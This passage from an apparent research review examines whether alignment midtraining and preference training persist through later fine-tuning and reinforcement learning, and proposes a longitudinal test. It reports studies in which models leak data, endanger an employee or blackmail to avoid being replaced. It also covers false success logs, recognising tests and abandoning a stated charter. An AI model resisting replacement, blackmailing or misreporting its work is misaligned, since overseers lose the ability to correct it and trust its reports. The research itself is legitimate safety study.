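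The order of the texts also mattered. The researchers gave two further branches the same safety text and filtered web text in opposite orders. On one set of harmful requests, DPO lowered refusals by 34.8 points when the safety text came last and by 50.7 points when it came first.

The 500 million tokens were about 1% of what the model had already been trained on. When the researchers repeated the experiment on a model trained on 4 trillion tokens, the difference between the branches fell from 9.1 points to about 0.5, so training on so few tokens may hardly affect a fully pretrained model. The safety branch also refused more harmless requests, which suggests that it kept a general tendency to refuse.

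Internal measures did not predict the difference. DPO changed the weights of the two branches by almost the same amount, and a refusal direction did not cleanly separate them. In a probe, the trained and sham-trained copies should therefore start from the same checkpoint, and the experimenter should report which data came last in that checkpoint's pretraining. Even then, two models with equal transfer scores may later lose the behavior at different rates.

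### Documents that change what fine-tuning teaches

Li and colleagues also tried midtraining, the document stage they added between pretraining and fine-tuning in the cheese experiment, on a safety problem. The documents discussed a specification that advised the model to accept its own replacement calmly, and the fine-tuning used short chats that followed the specification. The tests placed the model in a company's email system, where it could leak data or endanger an employee to avoid being replaced.

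Together, the two stages of training reduced the rate of misconduct from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Neither stage alone reduced it nearly as much. However, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents when the researchers fine-tuned it on up to 80,000 examples that included written reasoning. They caution that the benefit of midtraining might not persist under large amounts of reasoning training. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) notes that the researchers did not report capability tests for these models, so a loss of general ability could account for some of the improvement.

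A small amount of conflicting data can reverse such an effect. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) had models assign crews to trading ships. A model could choose a crew because a fairness charter supported that choice or because the crew was cheapest. The researchers first trained models on documents about one motive, then fine-tuned them on 8,192 assignments in which both motives led to the same choice. In the test cases, the two motives led to different choices, as in a held-out concept probe.

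GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 110 billion parameters, followed the charter in 90% of test cases after training on documents about the charter, 37% after training on unrelated text and 5% after training on documents about profit. The researchers then replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2%, with ones in which the cheapest crew was the correct answer but conflicted with the charter. The charter-trained model's rate fell to 13%. Increasing the charter documents from 190 million to 1 billion tokens raised it only to 17%.

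The model still knew the charter after this reversal. In chat, it recited the rules and endorsed following them over profit about as often as the model without the conflicting examples. An experimenter who retests a model after later training therefore has to check what it writes in its logs, because its answers to questions about honesty may not have changed. However, the setting was simple, and most of the results come from one seed.

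### What remains after reasoning training

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, fine-tuning was the last stage, but many developers follow it with reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) examined how much of midtraining's effect remains after that stage. It used documents from *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), which had pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on stories and articles about AI systems behaving well or badly. Documents about good behavior lowered their share of misaligned choices on multiple-choice questions from 45% to 9%. After supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless conduct, the rate was still 9%, compared with 34% for the model without the extra documents.

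OpenAI trained one copy of a model similar to its o4-mini on about 230,000 documents in which AI systems behave well, and a second copy on the same number of documents in which they behave badly. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then went through reasoning training, which included reinforcement learning but no safety training.

The results depended on how much the tests resembled the documents. On the multiple-choice questions from Tice and colleagues, the copies still ranked in the expected order, but with smaller differences than in the original study. On chat tests, the copy trained on good behavior and the copy trained on bad behavior scored about the same in all but two cases. In one of them, a test of concern for human well-being, the copy trained on bad behavior did better. On agent tests, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

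One explanation OpenAI offers is that documents of either kind make alignment problems more salient to the model. The effect would also fade under output patching if the documents taught the model a response to a certain type of scenario. But the tests may also have been further from the documents in the model's activations. OpenAI did not measure this distance, so the result doesn't distinguish output patching from concept shaping.

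Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic obtained a more lasting effect. They trained a small Claude model on documents about Claude's constitution, and the improvement in agent scenarios persisted throughout later reinforcement learning. Unlike OpenAI, they used reinforcement learning tasks that rewarded harmless behavior.

Cho, Tice and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Midtraining*, found that some effects last longer than others. They trained 120-billion-parameter models on documents about the same constitution and tested them after midtraining, after supervised fine-tuning and after further training on school mathematics. At the three stages, the models blackmailed 18.5, 18.7 and 17.5 percentage points less often than a control. They also handled conflicts between values and resisted pressure from a user better than the control, but only at the first stage.

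### Where the midtraining studies conflict

| Study | Training after the documents | Effect of the documents |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Chats that demonstrate the documents' values | Large in agent tests |
| Tice and colleagues | General fine-tuning and DPO, with some safety data | Large on multiple-choice questions |
| OpenAI | Reasoning training without safety data | Small on similar questions, no clear effect in agent tests |
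| Kutasov and colleagues | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning for harmlessness | Persistent in agent tests |
| Cho and colleagues | General fine-tuning, then school mathematics | Persistent for blackmail, temporary under pressure |
| Baines and colleagues | Examples that fit two motives | Large, but mostly reversed by 2% conflicting examples |

Li and colleagues' results are compatible with OpenAI's. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, the documents mainly changed what the model learned from later demonstrations of good conduct. OpenAI's models received no such demonstrations, so there was no comparable later training for the documents to influence. Li and colleagues also found that documents alone had much less effect than documents combined with demonstrations.

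The findings of OpenAI and of Kutasov and colleagues are harder to reconcile, because both groups tested agents after reinforcement learning. They used different rewards and different documents. OpenAI's documents described invented scenarios, while those used by Kutasov and colleagues were about the character of Anthropic's own model. Researchers could find out which difference matters by combining each type of document with each type of reinforcement learning.

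The training method may also matter. Baines and colleagues report that, in a model that answered without written reasoning, the effect of the charter documents fell from 34% to 8% when they replaced supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on the ambiguous assignments. A version that reasoned in writing sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

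### Apparent resistance to later training

A behavior can also seem to survive later training because of an unplanned cue, such as answer length. In the financial-advice experiments by Rao and colleagues, a second round of training on risky advice at first did not make the model misaligned, so the sound advice in between seemed to have given it lasting protection. After the researchers matched the lengths of the risky and sound answers, the second round did make the model misaligned.

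Length could mislead an experimenter in the same way after preference training. Admitting a mistake makes a log entry longer, so later training on short entries could reduce admissions even if that training has nothing to do with mistakes. The experimenter can check for this by repeating the later training with longer entries, or by comparing the log probability of an admission with that of an equally long continuation that doesn't mention the mistake.

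### Retesting after further training

Later training can change the admission rate by itself, so the sham-trained copy has to go through the same later training. Let $a_P$ be the admission rate of the preference-trained copy and $a_S$ the rate of the sham-trained copy. The remaining effect of the preference labels after an amount $t$ of later training is

$$G(t) = \log\frac{a_P(t)}{1-a_P(t)} - \log\frac{a_S(t)}{1-a_S(t)}$$

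In the invented example, the preference-trained copy reported 70% of mistakes in the model-near families and the sham-trained copy reported 42%, which gives $G(0) = 1.17$. Suppose that after reasoning training they report 75% and 70%. $G$ has then fallen to 0.25, about a fifth of its original value, because the sham-trained copy now reports nearly as many mistakes as the preference-trained copy. An experimenter who tested only the preference-trained copy would miss this and conclude that the behavior had persisted and even become stronger.

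The experimenter also has to recompute model distance, because later training may have changed how close failed backups are to wrong products in the model's activations. The sham-trained copy is better for this than the preference-trained copy, because it went through the same later training without learning the preference. The admissions that the preference-trained copy learned to make can make the two cases look more alike. The table shows how to read the combined results.

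| | Effect of the labels remains | Effect of the labels has disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| Families still close in the model | The link has probably lasted | The link has probably weakened, although the model still groups the cases |
| Families now far apart | The behavior no longer depends on the similarity that first spread it | The model may have stopped treating the cases as one concept |

Training a stronger model on the same preference pairs tests whether the training method works on a model that is already capable. It does not test Soares's prediction, which concerns a system that becomes much more capable after it acquires its dispositions.

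### Evidence on large capability gains

The reinforcement learning runs by Lu and colleagues are a small test of that order of events. Training on arithmetic removed some of the refusals the models had learned earlier, although the reward was unrelated to refusing. However, the gain in ability was narrow, and the models had only a billion parameters.

OpenAI's much larger models improved on every chat test except blackmail during reasoning training, so their conduct did not generally decline. But the reasoning training itself caused this improvement, so it isn't evidence that a disposition from earlier training survived. Kutasov and colleagues provide better evidence of survival, but they continued to reward harmless behavior.

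These results are a reason not to assume that trained dispositions persist by default. Whether they persist seems to depend heavily on what later training rewards. The studies can't settle the dispute, because none of them included the kind of leap in ability that Soares describes or tested whether the disposition depended on a concept the model already had.

### A longitudinal version of the test

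A more direct test would follow the same models through a large gain in ability:

1. Start from one checkpoint. Train several copies with the true preference labels and several with random labels.
2. Give every copy the same further training in mathematics, code and agent tasks. Remove examples that reward admitting or hiding mistakes, including tasks that give credit for a log that falsely reports success.
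3. Pause at levels of ability chosen in advance, such as each doubling in the length of task the model can complete.
4. At each pause, measure $G$ on new cases, recompute the model distances and concept directions, and repeat the removal of the mistake direction. Also instruct the model to report every mistake, to see whether it can still recognize them.
5. In separate branches, add counterexamples to the later training at rates such as 0.1%, 0.5% and 2%.
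6. If the behavior disappears, train both kinds of copy briefly on the original pairs. Faster relearning in the copies that once had the true labels would suggest that they had kept part of what they learned.

This design can also test a prediction of concept shaping that a single probe can't. The model in the invented example did not group a correct sum in the wrong currency with its other mistakes, and training hardly affected its behavior in that case. A more capable model might come to represent that case as a mistake too. Admissions should then spread to the currency cases without new preference training if they are linked to the concept, but not if they depend on a surface cue.

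Cho and colleagues ran part of such a test by following large models and a control through three stages. Their later training added little ability, they used no preference pairs, and they measured only behavior. But they released the models and invited others to study the activations, so researchers could add some of the internal measures without repeating the training. Geodesic Research, which worked on both this study and *Alignment Pretraining*, now focuses on alignment that lasts through long reinforcement learning.

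A more capable model may also be better at recognizing a test. If both copies admit every mistake because they recognize the test, $G$ will shrink even if the trained disposition is intact. The experimenter can reduce this problem by using cases that closely resemble ordinary use, and can check the models' written reasoning for mentions of being tested. Even a full series of pauses covers only the levels of ability that the models reach, so a disposition that lasts through all of them could still fail at the next level.
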